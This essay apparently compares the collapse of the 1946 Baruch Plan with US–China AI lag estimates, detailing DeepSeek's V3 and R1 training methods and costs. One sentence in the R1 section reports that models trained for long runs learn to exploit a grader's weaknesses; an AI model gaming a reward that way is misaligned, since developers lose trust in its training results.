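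In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to work out an American position. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Three others were company executives, and the fifth was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos. Oppenheimer taught his colleagues the physics and wrote most of *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

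The consultants first studied a treaty that would ban the bomb and rely on inspectors to check compliance, and they unanimously concluded that it would fail. Mining uranium and running a reactor are much the same work whether the product is for electricity or for weapons, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. They would also have to be almost everywhere. By one estimate, a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They would tend to know less about new techniques than the people they were checking, and few good scientists would want a career in policing and auditing. A government that suspected its neighbor of cheating would also have a strong reason to cheat itself.

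The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and its thorium, which a reactor can turn into bomb material. The Authority would run the mines, the enrichment plants and the plutonium reactors, and would do all research on atomic explosives. Under license, countries and companies could still operate small research reactors, make radioactive materials for medicine and eventually generate power. This would make the inspectors' job much easier, because any uranium mine that did not belong to the Authority would be illegal and nobody would have to prove what the ore was for.

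The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles over several countries. If one government seized those on its territory, its rivals would have similar ones on theirs. The consultants did not think UN guards could prevent a seizure, but other countries would see it happen and have time to respond. Baruch later estimated that a country could build a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, while a country starting from nothing might need several years. So the plan would have brought every country with a plant closer to a bomb, but a government could hardly have seized one without the others noticing.

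The least convincing part of the plan concerned fuel. Licensed power reactors would run on "denatured" uranium or plutonium, mixed with another form of the same element that made it unusable in bombs and hard to purify. Within two weeks of the plan's publication, doubts about this method led General Groves to call in leading Manhattan Project scientists to assess it, according to a State Department press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe think the consultants were wrong to trust denaturing and could plausibly have foreseen the mistake. The consultants did admit that the fuel could be purified, but they thought a government would need two or three years to turn the fuel from one such reactor into a few weapons.

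The Acheson–Lilienthal Report deliberately did not say when the United States would stop making bombs. It argued that the timetable would affect whether other countries accepted the plan, but not whether the plan would work, so diplomats could settle it later. It insisted only that control of uranium come first, starting with a worldwide survey. It also assured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would still have its plants and be in a favorable position, an advantage that Soviet readers could also recognize.

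### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. In his speech to the Commission, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority but added penalties for violators, which were to be as certain and immediate as possible. He also wanted no veto in atomic matters. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers can block action by the Security Council, so the Soviet Union could have vetoed its own punishment.

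Baruch also left room for private companies in uranium mining and refining, all of which the consultants had wanted the Authority to do itself. The consultants had left open when the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Baruch said it would do so only after the system of control was working and the punishments were in place.

The early survey of Soviet uranium was a central element of Baruch's plan, as Zaidi and Dafoe say, but it was also the Authority's first job in the consultants' earlier version. Baruch made the plan harsher and less flexible, but under either version Soviet officials would have had to open their country to foreign geologists while the Americans still had their bombs. That is a reason to doubt the common view that Baruch spoiled a plan the Soviet Union might have accepted.

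Baruch defended his position on the veto by saying that a ban without punishment was only a promise, and that there would be no time for debate once a country had started making bombs. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace made the stronger argument that if a great power broke the treaty, other countries would be free to do what they thought necessary, including going to war, and a Security Council veto could not stop them. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

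### Bombs first or inspectors first

Gromyko answered five days later. Under his three-page proposal, the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), countries would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Gromyko later denied that this meant only national punishment. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that in July he told a committee of the Commission that the Security Council could impose sanctions. At the same meeting he said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

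The two governments thus officially agreed that atomic bombs should be eliminated, but they disagreed about who should take the first risk. Under the sequence in the American plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits and atomic plants while the United States still had bombs and was free to make more. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its technical progress and the secrecy of its uranium, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, made a similar complaint in its first detailed attack on the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call this feature a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have withdrawn partway through, after learning a great deal and giving up little.

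The Soviet proposal required the United States to destroy its bombs before it had any reliable way of knowing what was happening inside the Soviet Union. The United States had also sent most of its wartime army home, while large Soviet forces remained in Europe. OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Energy Department, gives this as the reason American leaders would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls.

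The Soviet position on inspection shifted in the six months after Baruch's speech, though Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* is nearly right that neither side "budged an inch" in that period. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned his government that it looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On November 7 Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. Holloway, who describes these cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, doubts that they show a wish for a deal. Stalin was building a bomb and wanted to keep the Americans from gaining politically from theirs, so a reasonable-sounding alternative was useful.

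Whatever Stalin's motive, the change did not affect the veto or the order of the steps. On the morning of the December vote, Gromyko again asked for an early treaty banning the bomb. The Commission instead adopted an 85-page document that made the ban part of one comprehensive treaty on control, according to a news story from the time in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Some histories date the vote to December 31, probably because UN Security Council records give that date for the letter that sent the document to the Council. The vote took place in the Commission, where no country had a veto, although Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Council. The plan could go no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Council.

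The UN Security Council asked for a second report in March 1947, and the Commission went on meeting, but the main disagreement remained. As late as November 1948, a draft directive for the Soviet delegation described a proposed quota system for atomic production as useless unless it came with a ban on atomic weapons. By then the United States had proposed suspending the Commission's work, and most of the Commission's members supported the proposal. In the Security Council, the Ukrainian delegate Dmitry Manuilsky accused the Americans of trying to wreck earlier UN resolutions on removing atomic weapons.

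### How long the Americans thought they had

American officials negotiated without any agreed estimate of how long their atomic monopoly would last. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report said that the situation would change profoundly within "five to twenty years". Baruch spoke of "several years", while Groves usually said 20 years. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Groves personally convinced Truman in early 1946 that the monopoly would last a long time. One American war plan assumed that it would probably last until 1956.

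In the letter attached to the consultants' report, Acheson's committee estimated that the first American disclosures might save up to a year for a country able to build a bomb within five years. The committee added that there was serious doubt whether any country except Britain or Canada could move that fast. The Soviet Union tested its bomb less than three and a half years later, without those disclosures. Groves's signature on the letter was unsurprising, but Bush and Conant, who in 1944 had forecast three or four years, also signed. They may have changed their minds or accepted Groves's wording to get a unanimous letter.

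Groves's opinion was influential because people assumed he knew the most secrets. His confidence rested largely on his effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. That effort was itself secret, so officials who disagreed with him could not point out the weakness in his argument. Secrecy also hid how little the United States had to give up. It owned about seven bombs at the end of 1946, when one of its war plans called for 196. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the real number in 1947.

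Zaidi and Dafoe think the belief in a long monopoly shaped the American terms. In their account, Baruch and his associates preferred no agreement to a weaker one because they expected the United States to stay dominant in atomic weapons for decades even without a deal. Consistent with this, Bush and Conant, who had expected a short monopoly, supported international control early, while Groves wanted either a strictly enforceable ban or American supremacy. But the influence could have run the other way, since people who wanted to keep the bomb had a motive to believe that the Soviet Union was far behind.

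The military balance in Europe was another reason for the American terms. With Soviet troops in the middle of the continent and the American army going home, even a president who expected a Soviet bomb in 1949 would have hesitated to give up his own in 1946. The Americans believed their monopoly would last until the late 1950s or beyond, so they could let the talks die and try again later. That belief probably affected how much they minded failing more than it affected any particular clause.

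If the American government had known its monopoly would last only three more years, it might have made concessions, but it might instead have sent an ultimatum. In those years, several American generals and, for a time, the philosopher Bertrand Russell favored using or threatening force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that confidence in the American lead helped keep such ideas off the agenda.

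### Did they run out of time?

The Energy Department's history calls the Baruch Plan a dead letter by early 1947 and the later debate a token one. The negotiating record supports this, because both sides had stated their positions by June 19, 1946, and neither gave up anything essential in the next three years. A 2026 LessWrong post, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, instead says that time ran out, with the haggling continuing until the Soviet test in 1949 ended the chance for a central atomic authority. The UN was still discussing the subject that summer, but the obstacle was that the two sides' proposals were incompatible, not that they lacked time.

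Even if governments had reached an agreement in December 1946, there may not have been enough time to put it into effect before the Soviet Union built a bomb. Governments would still have had to ratify a charter, and the Authority would have had to hire its staff, survey the world's uranium and take over plants, which the consultants expected to take years. Kurchatov's first reactor had started five days before the vote, and the Soviet Union would have had to stop or hand over its program almost at once for the Authority to have come first. The thirty-two months between the vote and the first Soviet test would have been tight even with a willing Soviet government, and the number of months made little difference if the government was unwilling.

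The most important Soviet decision, Stalin's decree of August 1945, came nearly ten months before Baruch's speech. By the time any government made an offer, it would have had to stop the Soviet program rather than prevent it. If an American offer could ever have prevented the program, it would have had to come during the war, as Bohr had wanted.

### The competing explanations

Soviet determination to have a bomb is probably the strongest explanation for the failure of international control. Stalin seems not to have feared an arms race, and he was set against foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. The second point leaves open whether Stalin would have refused under any conditions or only because he expected the Americans to keep their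 weapons. Holloway's documents cannot settle this, since they come from late 1946, when Stalin had already committed huge resources to the bomb project.

The American terms gave Stalin good reasons to refuse. Besides showing its two cards, the Soviet Union would have had to trust an organization in which the United States and its allies had most of the votes. Inspectors could also have identified targets for an American attack. But better terms would not have solved the underlying problem, which Zaidi and Dafoe describe as a conflict between transparency and security. The Americans wanted enough access to be sure that there was no secret program anywhere in a very large country, and Stalin regarded access on that scale as a threat to his state. It is hard to think of a level of inspection that would have satisfied both.

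Distrust made all this worse, and it grew quickly while the Americans were writing their plan. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring, and the diplomat George Kennan sent his "Long Telegram" from Moscow, which argued against cooperation. The two countries also quarreled over Iran, Turkey and Eastern Europe. By mid-1946, when Baruch gave his speech, Truman was losing interest in a deal because he thought concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. In 1947 even Oppenheimer asked the American delegation to withdraw from the talks. Growing distrust is especially damaging to staged agreements because the side that moves first has to believe that the other will follow.

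Finally, the American monopoly made agreement harder because the two sides had nothing equal to exchange. If both had owned similar arsenals, each could have destroyed ten bombs on the same day and let the other watch. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal strength, in both atomic and conventional forces, among the few changes in circumstances that might have made an agreement possible. The monopoly did not give the Americans much leverage either. Byrnes had hoped in 1945 that the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with, and when it did not, he turned to cooperation. A long lead gave the United States time to propose rules, but it also made the Soviet Union less willing to accept rules that would preserve that lead.

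### Whether a deal was possible

There is a case that agreement on international control was possible. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it formally and publicly offered to give them up. The Soviet Union agreed to the UN commission and later to inspection in principle. On December 14, 1946, a committee of the General Assembly unanimously passed a disarmament resolution based on an American draft and containing most of the changes Molotov wanted. American opinion was at least open to the idea. In an October 1945 poll, 67% wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs, although only 17% supported control through the Security Council. Some of the obstacles also depended on who was negotiating. Truman soon regretted choosing Baruch, and a negotiator with less pride might have dropped the veto issue and offered an early date for ending bomb production.

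Zaidi and Dafoe, however, judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Without Baruch, there would still have been Stalin's atomic program, the Soviet refusal of intrusive inspection and the American need for a counterweight to the Soviet army. They think international control would have required a radically different situation, such as a Soviet Union content with second place. One historian they cite speculates that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the fall of 1945. They also warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, which is a reason for caution about what Stalin would never have accepted.

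On the available evidence, the pessimists are probably right about 1946. A milder American plan might have kept the talks friendlier and produced a limited agreement, perhaps a promise not to use the bomb, but not one that stopped the Soviet program. Bohr's 1944 proposal is harder to judge because nobody tried it. Stalin's spies had already told him about the Manhattan Project, so an official approach would have revealed little new to him, and he might have taken his allies' continued silence as a sign of what they meant to do with the bomb.

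## 2023–2024: the first estimates of the Chinese lag

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and the United States once again had a technical lead that nobody could measure well. Chinese companies had nothing comparable. When the search company Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, that spring, the company showed only prerecorded examples, and users later found that the bot made mistakes in basic math. Over the next 20 months, researchers and executives guessed how far behind China was, usually without saying what kind of lag they meant.

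| Date | Who | Estimate | Basis | Kind of lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Chinese AI researchers | at least 2 to 3 years | knowledge of the field | not stated |
| Before the 2024 elections | Eric Schmidt | 2 to 3 years | a visit to China | not stated |
| March 2024 | Kai-Fu Lee | under 12 months, for his own company | his company's models | probably backward-looking |
| April 2024 | Joe Tsai | possibly 2 years | OpenAI's lead | not stated |
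| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt | 2 or 3 years | chip shortages, sanctions | not stated |
| May 2024 | Zhao Hejuan | 10 years | number of top researchers | closest to forward-looking |
| July 2024 | Liang Wenfeng | 1 or 2 years | a figure in common use | not stated |
| September 2024 | Kai-Fu Lee | 6 to 9 months | the best Chinese models | probably backward-looking |
| October 2024 | Kai-Fu Lee | 5 months | a public ranking | milestone |
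| November 2024 | Eric Schmidt | China ahead | chips, power, subsidies | none |

### Two or three years

The Chinese researchers gave their figure of "two or three years" in conversations with policy analysts in the United States. They had some reason to be pessimistic. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had announced WuDao 2.0, which had ten times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, but the total was misleading because WuDao combined the predictions of several models. If the researchers meant that the Chinese models of mid-2023 were level with American ones from 2020 or 2021, their estimate is plausible. If they meant that China would need another two or three years to match GPT-4, it would have done so in mid-2025 at the earliest, which was about a year too late.

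Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had chaired a US government commission on AI and national security. He told TIME that China was two to three years behind the United States, a view he had formed on his first trip to China in three years. Fortune (2024) reports that he repeated the estimate in May 2024. Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* lists his reasons as chip shortages and sanctions.

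Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said much the same in a podcast that April. *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development 'by two years'* (Le, 2024) quotes him as saying that Chinese companies were "possibly two years behind" and that American export controls had "definitely affected" them. His opinion carried weight because few Chinese executives admitted so large a gap. But Alibaba had cancelled the spin-off of its cloud business five months earlier and blamed the export controls, so Tsai had an interest in stressing the damage they did.

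Both men's figures were out of date when they gave them. A country two years behind in the spring of 2024 would have had nothing as good as ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. But Epoch AI scores Yi-34B, a Chinese model from November 2023, about level with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model family behind the early ChatGPT. The figures were also poor forecasts. In September 2024, Tsai's company released Qwen2.5-72B, which scores two points above the version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI released the week after his podcast.

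Zhao Hejuan, the founder of the Chinese technology news site TMTPost, put the gap at ten years. Zhao (2024) conceded that China had needed no more than two years to match GPT-4 but denied that this measured the gap. China had about a fifth as many top AI researchers as the United States in 2022, and she thought the difference might have grown since. Her objection has some merit, since matching an old model doesn't show that a country could have invented it. But the ten-year figure is hard to defend, because a shortage of researchers may cause a lag without showing how long it is.

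In November 2024 Schmidt told Bloomberg that he had thought China was two to two and a half years behind, but "I'm now wrong", according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*. He named two new Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen and one that the transcript spells "Hongyong", probably Tencent's Hunyuan. At Harvard on November 18 he went further and said that the United States was falling behind (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). Schmidt had been too slow to notice that China was catching up, and then he overcorrected. Every leading model on Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American.

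### What Chinese founders said

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, founded the startup 01.AI in 2023 and revised his estimate every few months. When 01.AI released Yi-34B, he wrote that China was behind but that his model was globally competitive, according to The Decoder. *Leading China VC Kai-Fu Lee warns an investor reckoning is coming* (Hetzner, 2024) reports his claim the following March that 01.AI had cut its lag behind companies like OpenAI from eight years to less than 12 months within a year. In 2026 Lee recalled a gap of three to four years when ChatGPT appeared. Perhaps the eight years described his company's late start, while the later figure described China as a whole. Either way, a newcomer can close a gap of several years in much less time, because others have already shown what works.

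On May 13, 2024, Lee announced that 01.AI's new model, Yi-Large, had passed GPT-4 in reasoning and five other areas (Cheng, 2024, *AI expert's large model beats OpenAI's GPT-4*). He expected to fall behind again, saying, "When GPT-5 comes, we will be steps behind" (Rai, 2024). In September he put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind and weaker ones about 15 months, NBC Chicago reported. This was one of the few estimates to separate China's best companies from the rest.

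His most precise figure came in October, at the launch of another model, Yi-Lightning. Yi-Lightning had overtaken the May version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the LMSYS ranking, for which people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Lee counted five months between the two releases, according to TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024). This is a milestone lag that anybody could check. The ranking measures which answers people prefer, and Lee was promoting a product, but Epoch AI's scores show a similar lag behind GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-72B came out four months after GPT-4o and scores slightly higher. By October, though, OpenAI had a stronger model than GPT-4o.

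In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng said that people often spoke of a gap of one or two years, but that "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". Most Chinese companies copied the design of Llama, the open-weight model family from the American company Meta, and Liang thought this design was already two generations behind the frontier in efficiency. He argued that China would always be behind if it only ever followed.

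Liang also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to weaker model designs and training methods, and another to learning less from the same data. How long a delay this implies depends on how quickly efficiency improves. A fourfold handicap amounts to one year if the computing power needed for a given result halves every six months, and two years if it halves every 12 months. Liang did not make this conversion himself, but his estimate is compatible with the "one or two years" he disliked.

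### The measured lag: fourteen months

DeepSeek-V2 was the first Chinese model to reach GPT-4's level on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek released it on May 7, 2024, fourteen months after GPT-4 and the same day that Fortune published Schmidt's estimate of a two- to three-year lag. That fourteen-month gap is the widest in a series that runs to the end of 2025. The lag averages seven months across the series and never falls below four.

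The 14-month figure is both a milestone lag and the peak of the backward-looking lag, which was only about seven months in the fall of 2023.

DeepSeek-V2 scored 125.5, slightly below GPT-4's 125.8, but Epoch AI treats scores within one point of each other as equal. Each score also has a margin of error of several points in either direction. Qwen2.5-72B, at 129.3, was more clearly ahead and came out 18 months after GPT-4, so a stricter rule could have added up to four months to the estimated lag. Even 18 months is less than Tsai's two years.

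The Chinese testing team SuperCLUE also measured the gap, giving 32 models 2,194 questions in Chinese. In April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo still finished more than four points ahead of the best Chinese models. *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models*, from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, explains that four AI models graded the answers. One of them was GPT-4 Turbo itself, which might have favored its own style. The team checked 100 questions by hand, and the graders agreed with people about 94% of the time. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 also led in a separate test by Tsinghua University in April. By the middle of the year, five Chinese models had passed GPT-4 Turbo on SuperCLUE's test, according to the South China Morning Post.

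Later accounts disagree about the lag in this period almost as much as people did at the time. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) puts China's starting point at "up to five years behind", while Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites earlier estimates of 12 to 14 months. The shorter range fits the GPT-4 result. The five-year figure may reflect how far behind China seemed when ChatGPT appeared, but no Chinese developer took five years to match an American model of this period.

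### Reasons to expect a long lead or a short one

The main argument for a lasting American lead was about chips. Training a strong model takes thousands of specialized processors running for weeks, and the best ones came from the American company Nvidia. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Chinese factories were several generations behind, and by mid-2023 outside researchers had identified 17 Chinese language models trained on Nvidia chips and only three trained on Chinese ones. If the controls held, Chinese developers would have to use older or fewer chips while American developers kept buying better ones, and the gap would grow.

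Liang agreed that chips were the constraint. He said that the bans on chip shipments were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. Lee said that his competitors were training on 100,000 processors while 01.AI used 2,000. He did not predict that the lag would shrink further, and he thought that staying about six months behind was already a good result.

Others attributed the lag to talent, as Zhao did, or to data and regulation. Draft Chinese rules from April 2023 would have required developers to verify the accuracy of their training material, an enormous job for anyone using text from the web. A writer for Fortune (2024) who attended an AI conference in Shanghai that July agreed with Tsai's estimate of two years and blamed the limited amount of Chinese-language text online. This was the weakest of the arguments, because DeepSeek-V2 had matched GPT-4 two months earlier, so a shortage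 of Chinese text cannot have been much of a barrier.

The case for a short lead began with chips that Chinese companies already had. Export controls stop new purchases, but chips bought earlier keep working. Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, had acquired 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 processors, a stockpile that his associates had dismissed as a hobby, according to Fortune (2025). One industry analyst guessed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 newer Nvidia processors. In 2023 Chinese researchers could also legally rent advanced chips from American cloud companies. It was therefore too early in 2023 and 2024 to judge the controls by their results.

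Followers also had less to discover. American companies had published many of their methods, and Meta gave away whole models. Turing Post notes that 01.AI built its system on Meta's Llama. Liang said that there were no secrets in technology, though copying took time and money, and that keeping a model closed gave only temporary protection. Epoch AI's estimates support him, since they show that DeepSeek-V2 took about a twentieth of the computation GPT-4 had taken. This is consistent with Liang's fourfold handicap, because he was comparing Chinese developers with the best foreign ones of 2024, who had also become much more efficient since GPT-4.

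The talent argument also looked weaker after DeepSeek-V2. Liang said that nobody on its team had returned from abroad, and that most were recent graduates or doctoral students from Chinese universities. China may have had fewer of the world's top researchers, but it had enough good ones to reproduce GPT-4's performance and improve on the methods.

At Harvard, Schmidt said that limits on hardware had "worked for a while" but that Chinese companies had since built powerful chips. This is hard to reconcile with what Liang and Lee were saying in the same months. The gap narrowed while the limits were in force, but it might have narrowed faster without them. The evidence from 2024 suggests that the limits made catching up more expensive but did not prevent it.

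### The first reasoning models

The gap on SuperCLUE's test shrank from 30% in May 2023 to 1.3% by August 2024, according to ChinAI's *Chinese open source models lead foreign ones*. On September 12, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and the gap widened again to 8%. (Jamestown Foundation's *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured* dates this jump to August, before the model was out.) On harder questions that required multi-step reasoning and close attention to instructions, o1-preview scored 65 points and the best Chinese model, Zhipu AI's GLM-4-Plus, scored 51.

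These percentages cannot be converted into months, but Epoch AI's index also shows a jump. o1-preview scored almost seven points above the May version of GPT-4o, more than a year's progress at the pace of earlier models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released a week after o1-preview, scored six points lower than o1-preview.

o1-preview also weakened one of the arguments for a short lead. OpenAI hid the model's intermediate reasoning, so competitors could see that the approach worked but not what the model did on the way to an answer. Lee thought that many companies in both countries were already racing to build something similar.

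DeepSeek-V3 came out in the last week of December 2024 and scored about a point above o1-preview. Epoch AI gives V3 and its March 2025 update a single score, so the original may have been weaker. By the time V3 came out, OpenAI had released the full version of o1, which scored almost six points higher than V3. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on January 20, 2025.

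## 2025: DeepSeek's releases and the reaction to them

R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview and 46 days after the full version of o1. It scores 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, between o1-preview (135.3) and o1 (142.3), so DeepSeek's backward-looking lag that day was between one and a half months and a little over four. Within a week, investors, politicians and rival executives were arguing about what the release meant, some reacting to how good R1 was and others to how little it seemed to have cost.

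### A cheap base model

DeepSeek made R1 by giving its V3 model a second kind of training, so most of the work had gone into V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. In this design, called a *mixture of experts*, the model's layers contain many separate groups of parameters, the experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends it to the highest scorers.

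Routers tend to overuse a few experts, leaving the chips that hold the others idle. The usual remedy is to penalize uneven use during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number added to the expert's score when the router chooses which experts to use. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones. DeepSeek kept only a very small penalty as a safeguard.

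Several other changes saved computing power or memory. While a model writes, it has to keep a record of all the earlier tokens, and V3 compresses this record. DeepSeek also did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but faster to process. Its engineers arranged the work so that chips could keep calculating while data traveled between them. This mattered because the engineers were using Nvidia's H800, which had slower links to other chips. Nvidia had made it for China to comply with the export controls of 2022. The US government banned H800 sales to China in October 2023.

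The main training run took 2,048 of these chips about 55 days and covered 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

### Learning from right answers

OpenAI had hidden o1's intermediate reasoning, so other companies had to work out their own way to train such a model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's method. The researchers first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error, to the base version of V3. The training used problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer program could check.

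For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. The program rewarded an attempt for a correct final answer and for keeping the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The training software then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and four have the right answer, and count only the reward for the answer, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write text like the correct attempts and less likely to write text like the wrong ones, with a limit on how far it can change in one step. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, their rewards are the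 same and the model learns nothing from that question. DeepSeek's method saves memory and computing power because it doesn't need the second large model that the standard method uses to predict rewards.

R1-Zero learned to reason without being shown how. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. It began checking its work and starting again when something looked wrong. The word "wait" hardly appeared in its reasoning early in training but became common after step 8,000. DeepSeek chose not to have another AI model grade the reasoning, because in long training runs models learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses.

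R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3's base version and trained it on several thousand examples of readable reasoning, then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It kept the best of the resulting model's answers as new examples, added examples of other kinds of writing, and trained on the whole set. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. DeepSeek used 800,000 of its examples to train six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

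The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* mentions that V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series. DeepSeek therefore had some version of R1 before it released V3 on December 26, at least 25 days before the public had access to R1. OpenAI, meanwhile, had o3 but had not yet released it.

### How close R1 came to o1

In DeepSeek's own comparison, R1 was level with o1 on mathematics and competitive programming. It scored 79.8% on the AIME against 79.2% for o1, and its rating on the programming site Codeforces was 2,029 against 2,061. R1 was weaker on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it scored 71.5% to o1's 75.7%, and on SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts, where it scored 30.1% to 47.0%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it could not easily use o1 from mainland China.

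The claim that R1 matched o1 was therefore true of the subjects DeepSeek had trained hardest on, but across all subjects, Epoch AI puts R1 three points behind. The May 28 update, R1-0528, came within a point of o1, nearly six months after o1's release.

Press reports in January said that some people at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek later told the referees of the journal Nature that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI models. DeepSeek did acknowledge that V3's training data, which came from the web, included many answers written by OpenAI models. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure that R1 had not learned from OpenAI's reasoning examples, but he said that other laboratories had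 tried DeepSeek's recipe and it seemed to work well enough without them. The denial is believable for R1's reasoning, especially because o1 hid the reasoning text that DeepSeek would have wanted to copy. V3 probably did get some of its more general knowledge from OpenAI's outputs, as did most models trained on the web by then.

### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek published V3's training cost in the model's technical report in December 2024, and R1's in September 2025 with the version of the R1 paper that appeared in Nature. It calculated both figures by multiplying the hours of chip use by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

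| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Examples for training R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The September figure led to headlines such as CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. That sum is correct for the last three stages, but R1 was built on V3, so the amount to compare with the cost of an American model is closer to $5.9 million. Still, a company with a good base model could add reasoning quickly and cheaply. The training runs for R1-Zero and R1 took less than 12 days in total on 512 chips.

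Both figures leave out part of what DeepSeek spent to catch up. The V3 report states that its total excludes earlier research and trial runs. R1's total counts only H800 hours, so it omits DeepSeek's earlier tests of the method on a smaller model, which used older A100 chips. Analysts at Bank of America called the V3 figure "misleading" because of such omissions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That seems harsh on DeepSeek, which disclosed the main omission in the same paragraph as the total, but it is a fair criticism of much of the coverage.

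Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point in his January 29 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He valued the 50,000 or so recent Nvidia chips that DeepSeek reportedly had at about $1 billion. DeepSeek used only 4% as many chips to train V3. Amodei guessed that the largest American AI companies had only two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek, so in his view its total spending was not vastly different from theirs.

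Amodei also argued that V3 was no cheaper than anyone should have expected. By his estimate, the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost a third or a quarter as much by the end of 2024. Because he judged V3 to be somewhat worse than Sonnet, he allowed another factor of two, which made one-eighth of Sonnet's cost normal. He said only that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If it cost $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much, a smaller drop than the trend predicts.

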